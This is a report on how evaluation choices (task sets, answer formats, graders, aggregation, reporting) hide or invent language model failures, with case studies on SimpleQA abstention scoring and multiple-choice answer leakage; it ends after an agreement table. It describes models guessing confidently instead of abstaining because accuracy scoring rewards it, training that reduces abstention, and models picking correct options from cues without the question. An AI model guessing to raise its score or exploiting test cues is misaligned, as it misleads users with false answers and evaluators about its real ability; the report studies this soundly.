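# How evaluation practices determine which language model failures are seen and which are missed

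## How a test decides which failures are recorded

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a short word or part of a word) at a time. Evaluating a language model means giving it tasks and grading its output to find out what it can do and how it behaves. Developers evaluate their models during training and again before release, and government institutes, independent researchers and prospective customers also run tests. The most common kind of test is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which lets people compare models. An evaluation suite is the full set of tests that a developer or evaluator runs before drawing a conclusion about a model.

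Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) note in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that the European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A test can mislead the people who rely on it by missing a real failure or by recording one that never happened. Both errors usually result from decisions made while building or running the test, often for good reasons of cost or comparability.

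### One item, from question to score

GSM8K is a widely used benchmark of school mathematics problems whose test set has 1,319 questions. An item (one question or task in a benchmark) might read, "A shop has 7 boxes of 12 eggs. Nine eggs break. How many can it sell?" The answer in the key is 75.

A program puts the question in a prompt, perhaps with instructions on how to format the answer and a few solved examples, and sends it to the model. The model writes until it finishes or reaches a length limit the evaluator set. Since the reply may contain several lines of working, a second piece of code, the extractor, searches it for the final answer. The grader (whatever decides whether an answer passes) is in this case a comparison with the key, which records 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The program repeats this for all the items and averages the scores. The average goes into a table beside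 the model's name, and the transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did, stays in a log file.

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write this chain as a set of nested functions:

score = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

D is the dataset, P the prompt, I the procedure for running the model m, E the extraction and scoring of its replies, and A the aggregation into one number. Each function works only on the output of the one inside it, so information lost at one stage cannot be recovered later. When the team audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks on ten models, changing one setting at one stage could, at the extreme, move a model's score by more than 80 percentage points. Swapping one answer extractor for another moved the worst-affected score by 79.7 points, but the median effect among the affected models was 1.3 points. Because a setting can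 badly distort one model's score while barely affecting the others, its effect is easy to overlook.

### Six choices

The evaluator makes six choices along this path: which tasks to set, what form the answer takes, what conditions the model works under, what grades the answer, how to combine the grades, and what to report. The first five correspond roughly to the stages in the formula. The sixth comes after the score is calculated, and the evaluator can still leave out a failure at that point.

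A test's tasks are the first limit on which failures it can record. If a company tests a pharmacy assistant on 500 questions that are all about adult doses, the test won't reveal that the assistant gets children's doses wrong, however good the grader is. Real benchmarks can be this lopsided. In four of the eight that Berriche and colleagues audited, over 95% of the questions tested knowledge and hardly any tested analysis. A model could do well on all four by defining every type of attack, even if it couldn't diagnose any.

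A test's answer format can hide a failure. Suppose a legal benchmark asks whether a contract clause is enforceable and accepts only "yes" or "no", so that nobody has to interpret the answers. The model correctly answers "yes", but if asked for its reason, it would have cited a statute that does not exist. The benchmark misses this failure because the format leaves no room for a reason.

Test conditions include whether the model gets a single question or a whole conversation, whether it has tools such as web search, and how much it may write. Suppose a tenant asks an assistant about a deposit and gets the right answer, then replies "I think you're wrong", and the assistant abandons its answer. A test that sends one message per item ends before this mistake occurs. Conditions can also create failures. When Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, raised one model's output limit on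 GSM8K from 8 to 1,024 tokens, its score rose from 0.08% to 93.18%, because the 8-token limit had cut off every reply.

The grader may be an answer key, a program, a set of unit tests (small programs that check whether code works), a person, or another language model (a model judge). Exact matching against a key is the usual method; Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, found it in 81.3% of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed. It is easy to run and repeatable, but it can pass wrong answers and fail correct ones. Suppose the extractor takes the last number in the reply to the egg question, where the correct answer is 75. "The shop can sell 84 eggs, not 75" passes because it ends with 75, while "It can sell 75 of the eggs from its 7 boxes" fails because the last number is 7. Verma applied three extraction rules to the same set of replies and got scores of 54.59%, 87.87%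 and 90.37%.

Combining grades can hide a failure that the grader recorded. Suppose a suite has 900 items in English and 100 in Swahili, and a model passes 95% of the English items and 20% of the Swahili ones. Its overall score is 87.5%, which looks respectable even though the model is close to useless in Swahili. Combining the results of repeated attempts can also hide failures. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, contrasts two ways of scoring a system that gets several tries at each task. A system that succeeds on 75% of tries has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, and about a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. The first figure suits a programmer who can throw away bad drafts, while the second is closer to what matters for a customer who needs the system to work every time.

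Published results can omit failures that a test recorded. Imagine a booking assistant that completes 92% of its test tasks, but whose transcripts show that in 15 of those successes it charged the customer twice before issuing a refund. The launch announcement includes only the 92% figure. That figure is accurate, and a table listing every oddity would be unreadable, but only people who read the transcripts will know about the double charges. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to keep full logs because summary statistics are not enough on their own.

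### False passes and false failures

A false pass is a failed answer or task that the grader records as a success, such as "84 eggs, not 75". A false failure is a sound answer or task that the grader records as a failure, such as "75 of the eggs from its 7 boxes".

False failures can substantially lower a model's score. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether an agent can reproduce published research results. The grader rejected "96.12" when the answer key had "96.124991…", and some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after the team fixed these problems and gave the model a less restrictive software set-up, so the grader's errors do not account for the whole increase.

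How the two errors affect a score is simple arithmetic. Let s be the true success rate, a the false-pass rate (the share of failed answers that the grader accepts) and b the false-failure rate (the share of sound answers that it rejects). Then

reported score = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a

The first term counts the sound answers that get through and the second counts the failed ones that do. With s = 0.40, a = 0.30 and b = 0.05:

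0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.38 + 0.18 = 0.56

Of every 1,000 answers, 400 are sound and 600 are failures. The grader passes 380 of the sound answers and 180 of the failures. The report therefore shows 560 successes, almost a third of which are actually failures, and 440 failures, only 20 of which are actually sound answers. An evaluator who checks the grader by reading only the answers it rejected will find it nearly always right and will see none of the 180 failures it passed.

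*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relation for model judges and shows that the score is too high when a model's true success rate is below a/(a + b) and too low when it is above. In the example, this turning point is 0.30/0.35, or about 0.86, so a model that truly succeeds 95% of the time would score about 92%. At the turning point, the score is exactly right because false passes and false failures cancel, but the grader still passes three failures in ten.

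Grading errors also distort comparisons between models. The formula can be rearranged as a + s(1 − a − b), so with these error rates every real improvement shrinks to 65% of its size, and a rise from 0.40 to 0.60 appears as a rise from 0.56 to 0.69. The models stay in the right order if a and b are the same for both, but these rates can differ. If a new version is still right 40% of the time but writes its wrong answers more persuasively, and a rises from 0.30 to 0.45, its score rises from 0.56 to 0.65. An evaluator who has measured a and b can solve the equation for s, as Lee and colleagues do, but has to measure them again for each model.

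### Construct validity and coverage

The formula accounts only for the grader. In it, s is the true success rate on these items, in this format and under these conditions. A perfect grader would report s accurately even if the items were the wrong ones.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or behaviour it is said to measure. The term comes from psychology, where a construct is something that nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. In Bean and colleagues' example, GSM8K, the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. A high score supports a claim about reasoning only if the task tests reasoning and the metric measures success at the task. The first condition fails if a model has memorised the problems, and the second fails if it reasons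 correctly but loses marks for the layout of its answer.

The coverage of a test suite is the share of the failures one cares about that at least one of its tests could bring out. If a hospital lists 20 ways in which an assistant could harm a patient, and its tests could provoke 12 of them, coverage is 60%. A covered failure can still go unrecorded, because the test may not provoke it on a given run, or the grader may let it through. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) formally defines coverage for simulated models as the number of traits that at least one question activates, divided by the number of traits that exist.

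That second number is known in a simulation but not in practice, and the hospital's 60% is 60% of a list that somebody wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as one of the main limits of current testing, because a model has too many different uses for anyone to foresee every way it might fail.

A long list of benchmarks does not necessarily test for a wide range of failures. Berriche and colleagues scored their ten models on 23 tasks and found that a single underlying dimension accounted for 95.25% of the variation in the scores. This is limited evidence, because ten models is a small sample and two tasks can rank models alike while exposing different mistakes.

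### Why a missed failure outlasts the test

Developers use test scores to choose how to train a large model. Training one several times over costs too much, so they train small models with different data or methods, score them, and scale up the approach that scores best. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) describes decisions about architecture, training method and data that all rest on such comparisons. *Olmo 3* (2025), which introduces an openly published family of models, presents one test suite built for small-scale decisions about data and another for decisions later in training.

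Suppose two candidate versions of a model differ in how often they invent citations, and no test in the suite checks citations. If the version that invents more of them scores a point higher on the suite, the developer keeps it and builds the next version from it. The developer didn't intend to favor invented citations, but nothing in the process selected against them. This problem predates today's chatbots. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents models, in medical imaging and other fields, that did equally well on a test and then behaved very differently in use.

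Small decisions about scoring can determine which model ranks first. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) ranked six existing Norwegian models that differed only in the text collection they were trained on. They used two evaluation set-ups with different answer formats, scoring and averaging. The two rankings were largely reversed, and the collection that was best under one set-up was worst under the other. The researchers chose this pair of set-ups as an illustration, so most set-ups may disagree less. But a developer using only one of the two would have had no sign that the ranking depended on the set-up.

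The problem is worse when a failure raises the score, as with the persuasive wrong answers above. Eicher simulated repeated selection among models whose traits each had a test score and a separate real value. When the two were unrelated, harmful traits that scored well rose from about a quarter of all traits to about 35%. When they matched perfectly, there were no such traits at the start and none appeared. The traits were invented and the percentages don't apply to any actual developer, but the mechanism requires only that models are selected by score.

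When Anthropic was teaching Claude when to search the web, it tested both questions that call for a search and questions that the model should answer from memory. Testing only the first kind risks producing a model that searches for almost everything. Anthropic writes in its guide that "one-sided evals create one-sided optimization." The International Network warns that automatic grading also pulls evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. A failure that is hard to grade may therefore never get a test.

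For each of the eight cases that follow, this report examines at which of the six choices a real failure was missed or a false one was recorded, and how the error was discovered.

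## Grading by accuracy alone: the SimpleQA case

SimpleQA is a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, such as the years in which a named politician served as vice president. A model judge grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The last group holds abstentions, which are replies such as "I don't know" that decline to answer. The grader can therefore detect hallucinations, the term researchers use for false statements that a model makes confidently. Accuracy, the share of all questions that a model got right, hides these failures because a false answer and an "I don't know" both count as zero. Developers often quote this figure, although the benchmark's creators did not intend it as the headline result.

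Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini, on SimpleQA in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. Three of the four authors did the work at OpenAI.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

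On SimpleQA, o4-mini's accuracy was 20.6%, 4.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini's 16.0%. It gave about 200 more right answers than GPT-5-mini, but also about 2,400 more wrong ones. When GPT-5-mini did answer, it was right 43% of the time, against 21% for o4-mini. The accuracy scores alone don't show how many wrong answers each model gave or how often it was right when it answered.

An earlier run showed the same pattern with somewhat different numbers. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that the newer model got 22% right and 26% wrong, while o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong.

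### Why a guess never scores worse than a blank

Suppose a grader gives 1 for a correct reply and 0 for everything else, including abstentions, and suppose the model knows this. For a given question there are n plausible answers, and the model attaches some probability to each. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best reply, whatever those probabilities are:

1. Abstaining scores 0 for certain.
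2. An answer that the model thinks has probability p of being correct scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is p.
3. At least one of the n answers is correct, so their probabilities add up to at least 1, and the largest of them is at least 1/n.
4. Since 1/n is more than 0, the model's best guess has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Grading by accuracy alone rewards guessing even when the guess is very unlikely to be right. A model that doesn't know a person's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it. If it guesses for 3,650 people, it can expect about 10 right answers and 3,640 wrong ones. At one point per right answer, it will score about 10 points more than a model that answered "I don't know" every time.

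The proof establishes which reply scores best, but it does not show that any model infers this, or even has information about how a test is graded. A developer who selects models by score will still tend to keep the one that guesses more.

### Giving credit for an abstention

The remedy is to give credit for abstaining. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0, and an abstention t, where t is at least 0 and less than 1. If a model has probability p of being right, answering scores p on average and abstaining scores t, so the model should answer only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a model with a 60% chance of being right should abstain, and one with an 80% chance should answer. When t is 0, the score is ordinary accuracy.

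The same rule can take the form of a penalty for errors. Subtract t from all three scores and divide by 1 − t. A correct answer still scores 1, an abstention now scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −L, where

L = t/(1 − t)

Shifting and scaling every score in the same way cannot change which model scores higher. The penalty is 1 when t is 0.5, 3 when t is 0.75, and 9 when t is 0.9. Examiners have long used similar rules on people. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 preprint, lists India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT as examples.

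With a penalty of L for each wrong answer, GPT-5-mini scores 16.0 − 20.8L on SimpleQA and o4-mini scores 20.6 − 76.8L. The scores are equal when L is 4.6/56.0, or about 0.08.

| Penalty per error | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | A model that never answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 16.0 | 20.6 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 10.8 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 | 0 |
| 3 | −46.4 | −209.8 | 0 |

Any penalty above 0.08 for a wrong answer therefore reverses the ranking. Preferring o4-mini makes sense only if a wrong answer does less than a twelfth as much harm as a right answer does good. That may be true for someone trying to remember an actor's name, who can check a suggestion in seconds, but it is probably true of few other uses.

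At a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, both models score below one that replies "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. This is also the best argument for continuing to report accuracy, because a model that never answers is useless and has an accuracy of zero, yet a heavy enough penalty would rank it first. Evaluators who use accuracy also don't have to decide how bad an error is. Kalai and colleagues accept that no single penalty suits every question, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less damage than inventing the load limit of a lift.

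Another problem with the comparison is that nobody had told the two models how their answers would be scored. GPT-5-mini may have abstained because it treated the questions as ordinary requests rather than an exam. The researchers therefore ran both models again with an instruction to make their best guess, since only correct answers would earn credit.

GPT-5-mini now got 21.8% of the questions right and 76.7% wrong, while o4-mini got 20.2% right and 79.3% wrong, so GPT-5-mini was ahead on accuracy too. It had originally scored lower because it was willing to abstain, and people who read accuracy as a measure of factual knowledge had drawn the wrong conclusion about which model knew more. The second run also suggests that GPT-5-mini had mostly been right to abstain. The share of questions it attempted rose by about 62 percentage points, but the share it answered correctly rose by only about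 6, so fewer than one in ten of the answers it had withheld would have been right.

### How common this kind of scoring is

To see whether SimpleQA was typical, the same team looked at ten influential benchmarks, taken from four leaderboards in June 2025. Nine of the ten give no credit for abstaining. The benchmarks cover science and general knowledge (GPQA, MMLU-Pro), mathematics (Omni-MATH and the hardest part of MATH), reasoning (BBH, MuSR), following instructions (IFEval), fixing software (SWE-bench), expert questions from dozens of fields (Humanity's Last Exam) and replies to real users' requests (WildBench).

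WildBench is the exception, but it gives minimal credit for abstaining. Its model judges score replies from 1 to 10. Their instructions assign a 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user in a meaningful way, which would probably include "I don't know". A fair reply with some issues, such as hallucinations, gets a 5 or 6. A helpful-looking reply with an invented fact can therefore score higher than an abstention.

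Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and the problem matters more for some than for others. IFEval sets tasks such as writing a 300-word summary without commas, where a model seldom has a reason to say it does not know. Tests that reward abstention also existed at the time. HELM, the large collection behind one of the four leaderboards, includes a bias test called BBQ in which "I don't know" is often the correct answer. However, BBQ is on a separate safety leaderboard, and the review covered the main ones. The authors argue that adding another specialised hallucination test cannot do much while nearly all the prominent scores reward guessing over abstaining.

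Scoring can explain why developers keep models that guess, but Kalai and colleagues trace the false answers themselves to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. They prove that a model's rate of false statements after this stage is at least roughly twice its error rate on an easier task, telling valid statements from invalid ones. Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has seen a stranger's birthday at most once cannot tell the true date from 364 false ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts false answers to at least 20% of birthday questions. This holds even if the text contains no errors, but it applies only to models that have just finished pretraining. Later training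 can teach a model to abstain.

### Telling the model the rule

The paper proposes open rubrics, which are scoring rules stated to the model together with the question. For example, a prompt might end by stating that a correct answer earns full credit, an abstention half and a wrong answer none. The paper recommends adding such rules to existing benchmarks so that a model could no longer raise its main scores by guessing blindly.

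A February 2026 experiment tested whether a developer who looked only at the scores would adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. It used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded. The method has the model answer each question twice, independently, and then judge whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if they don't, it abstains. Each model went through all of SimpleQA with and without this check. In the table, "unstated" means that the prompt did not mention scoring, and the penalties are per wrong answer.

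| Model | Penalty 0, unstated (accuracy) | Penalty 1, unstated | Penalty 0, stated | Penalty 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| with the check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| with the check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| with the check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
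| with the check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The share of wrong answers is the first column minus the second. The check cut this share from about 28% to about 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from about 44% to about 14% for GPT-5. But accuracy fell for all four models, because some of the answers the check threw out were correct. A developer who judged by accuracy would have rejected a method that removed about two-thirds of the errors in three of the four models.

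In the other three columns, the check helps every model. The second column shows that a penalty is enough to reverse the result, even when the model isn't told about it. The rows without the check show the separate effect of stating the rule. Telling Grok 4 about a penalty of 1 raised its score from 0.02 to 0.22. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 to guess raised its accuracy by nine points and closed most of its gap to GPT-5 and Grok 4, so part of that gap also came from a difference in willingness to answer.

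The gains of one or two points in the third column do not show that abstaining more can raise accuracy, which the proof above rules out for a model that judges its own chances correctly. Abstaining is pointless with no penalty, so the researchers changed the method for this column and had the model compare its two answers and give the better one. The gains come from having two tries at each question.

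Stating the rule did not make the models cautious enough, either. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the check, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, which was worse than if they had never answered.

### Objections to open rubrics

People rarely tell a chatbot how much a mistake would matter to them. A test that always states a penalty for mistakes therefore measures how a model behaves under unusual conditions, and Kalai and colleagues concede that the ordinary format is closer to real use. In their own results, adding one instruction to the prompt cut GPT-5-mini's abstention rate from 63.2% to 1.5%. A model that behaves well when the prompt states a penalty might still invent answers when it doesn't, so an evaluator interested in both situations has to test both.

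Sorting replies into correct, wrong and abstained is also crude. It has no category for "Probably 1912, but check", which is more useful than either a flat "1912" or "I don't know". It treats a date one year out the same as a date a century out.

Calibration error, which Humanity's Last Exam reports next to accuracy, is useful to know but does not measure hallucination. It measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often its answers are right. A model that answers every question falsely with 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. It is still more harmful than that score suggests, because some users will read the answer and ignore the warning. A model that is always right but reports 0% confidence has the worst possible calibration error, even though it never hallucinates.

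### Does the scoring cause the guessing?

Grading by accuracy alone hides false answers, but the evidence that it also produces them is less direct. Kalai and colleagues argue that it does, because developers select models by score. OpenAI's post is more guarded. It says that "evaluations themselves do not directly cause hallucinations" but argues that most of them encourage guessing. The experiment with the four models shows which method a developer who selects by score would choose. Settling the question would require training two copies of a model under different scoring rules and comparing how often they guess, which the experiment did not do.

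Developers can evidently resist the incentive to maximize accuracy when they want to. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below an older model on SimpleQA accuracy, and then advertised the newer model's lower error rate.

Right-or-wrong grading can also enter training directly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and training reinforces the ones that pass. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) examined how this kind of training affects abstention. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some leave out a necessary fact, such as the dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine. The team also made new questions by deleting background information from mathematics and science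 problems, including those in GSM8K.

Researchers tested Tülu 3, an openly published family of models, after each stage of training. In the first two stages, the model learned from example replies and then from preferences between replies, and it became better at abstaining on most kinds of question. It became worse at abstaining after the third stage, which used verifiable rewards. The researchers also compared two models trained to reason at length against the ordinary models they were built from. When they should have abstained, the reasoning models did so 24% less often on average, including in mathematics and science, the subjects they had been trained on.

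In many cases the reasoning models expressed doubt in their working but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that such models register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to say so. One would expect this behavior if training had rewarded only definite answers.

This is suggestive, but Kirichenko and colleagues only hypothesize that the reward reduces abstention. Each stage of training also brought new data, which can reduce abstention by itself. Tülu 3 got sharply worse at questions with missing information during the first stage, before any right-or-wrong reward was used, and the team suspects that the training examples included too few such questions. The model judge that identified abstentions agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, so small differences may not mean much. The models in the study, such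 as GPT-4o and o1, are also several generations old. Right-or-wrong rewards probably contribute to guessing, but nobody has measured how much of today's guessing they account for.

### Newer tests that penalise wrong answers

Some widely read rankings now subtract points for errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics from six fields, including law, health and software engineering. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models. The main score runs from −100 to 100. A right answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one and an abstention leaves the score unchanged, which is the rule above with a penalty of 1. When the benchmark came out, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the best scored 13.

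Models have improved a great deal since then. On 1 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the leaderboard for the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a score of 54. The two figures come from different sets of questions, but the newer set is harder because the company removed questions that most models could answer.

The same leaderboard reports accuracy separately, and a different model, Claude Fable 5.1, led on that measure with 68%. Its main score was 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined or partly answered about 10%. The published figures imply that Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly, and declined or partly answered more than a third. As in the SimpleQA comparison, the more accurate model also made more errors, but these models are much stronger and the trade-off is closer. Their order reverses at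 a penalty of roughly 0.5 per error, compared with 0.08 for the SimpleQA models. Someone who can easily check the answers could reasonably choose Claude Fable 5.1, but Gemini 4 Carbon is probably the better choice otherwise.

A third model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right, not among all its answers. By this definition, Claude Fable 5.1's rate is about 69%, although it answered only 22% of all questions wrongly. A model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of 0%, so the hallucination rate can mislead on its own, just as accuracy can.

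Kalai and colleagues wanted penalties in the main scores, not only in specialist tests, and this has begun to happen. Artificial Analysis publishes a headline ranking, the Intelligence Index, that averages several benchmarks. In January 2026 it dropped three of them, including MMLU-Pro, and added AA-Omniscience and others, as *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) also removed GPQA because the best models had nearly mastered it. The index therefore no longer includes two of the ten benchmarks in the 2025 review, and AA-Omniscience is now one of its nine tests.

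A model can now climb this ranking by hallucinating less. When Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed the model's gains partly to fewer hallucinations. Artificial Analysis still reports accuracy, though. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) described a newer OpenAI model's factual knowledge by its place in the accuracy ranking, second to Claude Fable 5.2.

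Other tests have changed their rules in similar ways. In its version of a benchmark of legal work, Artificial Analysis now gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if the document meets every criterion. It built another index, for models that make decisions about documents, partly from the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam, to which it added an option to decline.

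## Multiple-choice questions: correct picks without correct answers

To answer a multiple-choice question, the model picks from a list of options and gives the letter of its choice. The grader only has to compare that letter with a key, which is one reason GPQA, MMLU-Pro and many other benchmarks use the format. But people who ask a chatbot a question rarely supply a list of possible answers, so the model has to produce the answer itself.

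Picking the right option can be much easier than producing the right answer. Suppose a model can produce the answer to 40 of 100 four-option questions. On the other 60, it can rule out two options and guess between the rest, which earns it about 30 more correct picks and a total score of about 70%. If people take that score as the share of questions the model can answer, they count about half of its 60 failures as passes.

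Options can also give an answer away. One MMLU-Pro item asks for the total change in entropy when 14 grams of nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The answer is zero, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Nine of the ten options end in J/K and the correct one is 0 with no unit, so someone who knows no physics could pick it as the odd one out. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how Gemma 3 27B answered this question with and without the options. Both times it calculated only the gas's gain, about 2.9 J/K. With the options, it then chose the closest value listed, 3.2 J/K. That was wrong, but a faulty calculation would have passed on a question where the closest option happened to be correct.

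### Answering without the question

To measure how much the options reveal about the correct answer, Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. They then tested it on lists of options it had not trained on.

| Benchmark | Subject | Chance | Options only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | common misconceptions | 50% | 83% |
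| GoldenSwag | how everyday scenes continue | 25% | 93% |
| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | harder exam questions | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | graduate-level questions | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | questions about images | 10% | 51% |

Three of these benchmarks are attempts to improve older ones. TruthfulQA's creators cut the number of wrong options from three to one after other researchers scored well by picking the odd one out. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag meant to contain fewer such cues, yet the trained model scored higher on it than the 87% it scored on HellaSwag. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the extra ones. The added options lowered the score from guessing to 10%, but the options-only model still scored slightly higher than on MMLU.

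The experiment shows that right and wrong options differ in ways a model can learn, but not that the models people test rely on those differences. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Even a model that can exploit the options may not do so when it also has the question.

To look for signs of such reliance, Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, assembled 820 common-sense questions in pairs. Both questions in a pair have the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", and each option is the answer to one of them. A model that ignores the question can do no better than chance on such a set. Models that owed their high rank to the options should therefore have dropped down the ranking, but none of the 12 models tested fell far. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings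 are identical, was 0.88 or 0.91, depending on how many solved examples the prompt contained. The models were from the Llama 2 generation, though, and newer ones can infer more from the options.

Ovcharov (2026) used 11,990 four-option questions from the exam for Ukrainian appeal-court judges in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*. For each question, Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options, eight times in random orders, and discarded the items it got right at least five times, along with a few for which it gave too few readable replies. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku scored 20%, which is below chance, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%. Removing the items that one model can guess evidently does not protect a benchmark against a stronger model.

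Most of the other models scored close to chance after Ovcharov subtracted the points each would get just from favoring certain letters. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29% by answering A on 92% of the items. The questions and answer key had been public since 2024, but further checks gave no evidence that the strong models were answering from memory.

Picking the correct option without seeing the question still requires some knowledge. In one of the Ukrainian items, a wrong option replaces the law's "minor everyday transactions" with "various everyday transactions", and detecting the change takes knowledge of the civil code. The score therefore reflects knowledge of which statements of the law are correct, but not necessarily the ability to identify which rule answers a given question.

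Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) read the reasoning that three models wrote when they saw only the answer options, not the question, in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*. Some of the reasoning was shallow, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options or tried to reconstruct the missing question. On a set of school science questions, when a model guessed the question and then picked the right option, its guess matched the original 83% of the time. A model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of how it reached its answer, and the researchers treat it only as soft evidence.

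### How much credit comes from elimination

An experiment in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, September 2026) measured how much of a score comes from ruling options out. It combined the options from several questions about the same text into one list and asked the model to match each question with its answer. Five questions with four options each make a list of 20. A model that recognises the right answer should still find it there, but one that relied on eliminating three weak alternatives also faces the plausible answers to four other questions. The paper calls the resulting loss of accuracy the elimination credit.

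All 18 models lost accuracy. On QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, the loss ranged from 3 percentage points for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest model, to 24 for Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b. When the extra options came from unrelated passages, the text models did at least as well as under ordinary multiple choice, so the longer list did not cause the loss. The models did little or no reasoning before answering, so the figures may differ for models that reason at length.

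### Multiple choice against the true grade

The mathematics benchmark MATH lets researchers directly compare how well models pick answers and how well they produce them. Its answers are numbers or formulas that a program can check, and it also has a multiple-choice version. Chandak and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B answer the hardest MATH questions without options and treated the program's result for each reply as the true grade. They then compared other grading methods with these true grades, question by question.

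Their measure of agreement was Scott's pi:

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of questions on which two graders agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given the average of their pass rates. π is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Pₒ alone can make a careless grader look reliable. If 70% of the answers are correct, a grader that passes everything matches the correct grade 70% of the time. But the average of the two pass rates, 100% and 70%, is 85%, so Pₑ is 0.85² + 0.15², or 0.745, and π is −0.18.

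| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice, taking the option the model finds likeliest as a continuation of the question | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Multiple choice, with the model judging each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B matching replies to the reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matching replies to the reference answer | 0.98 |

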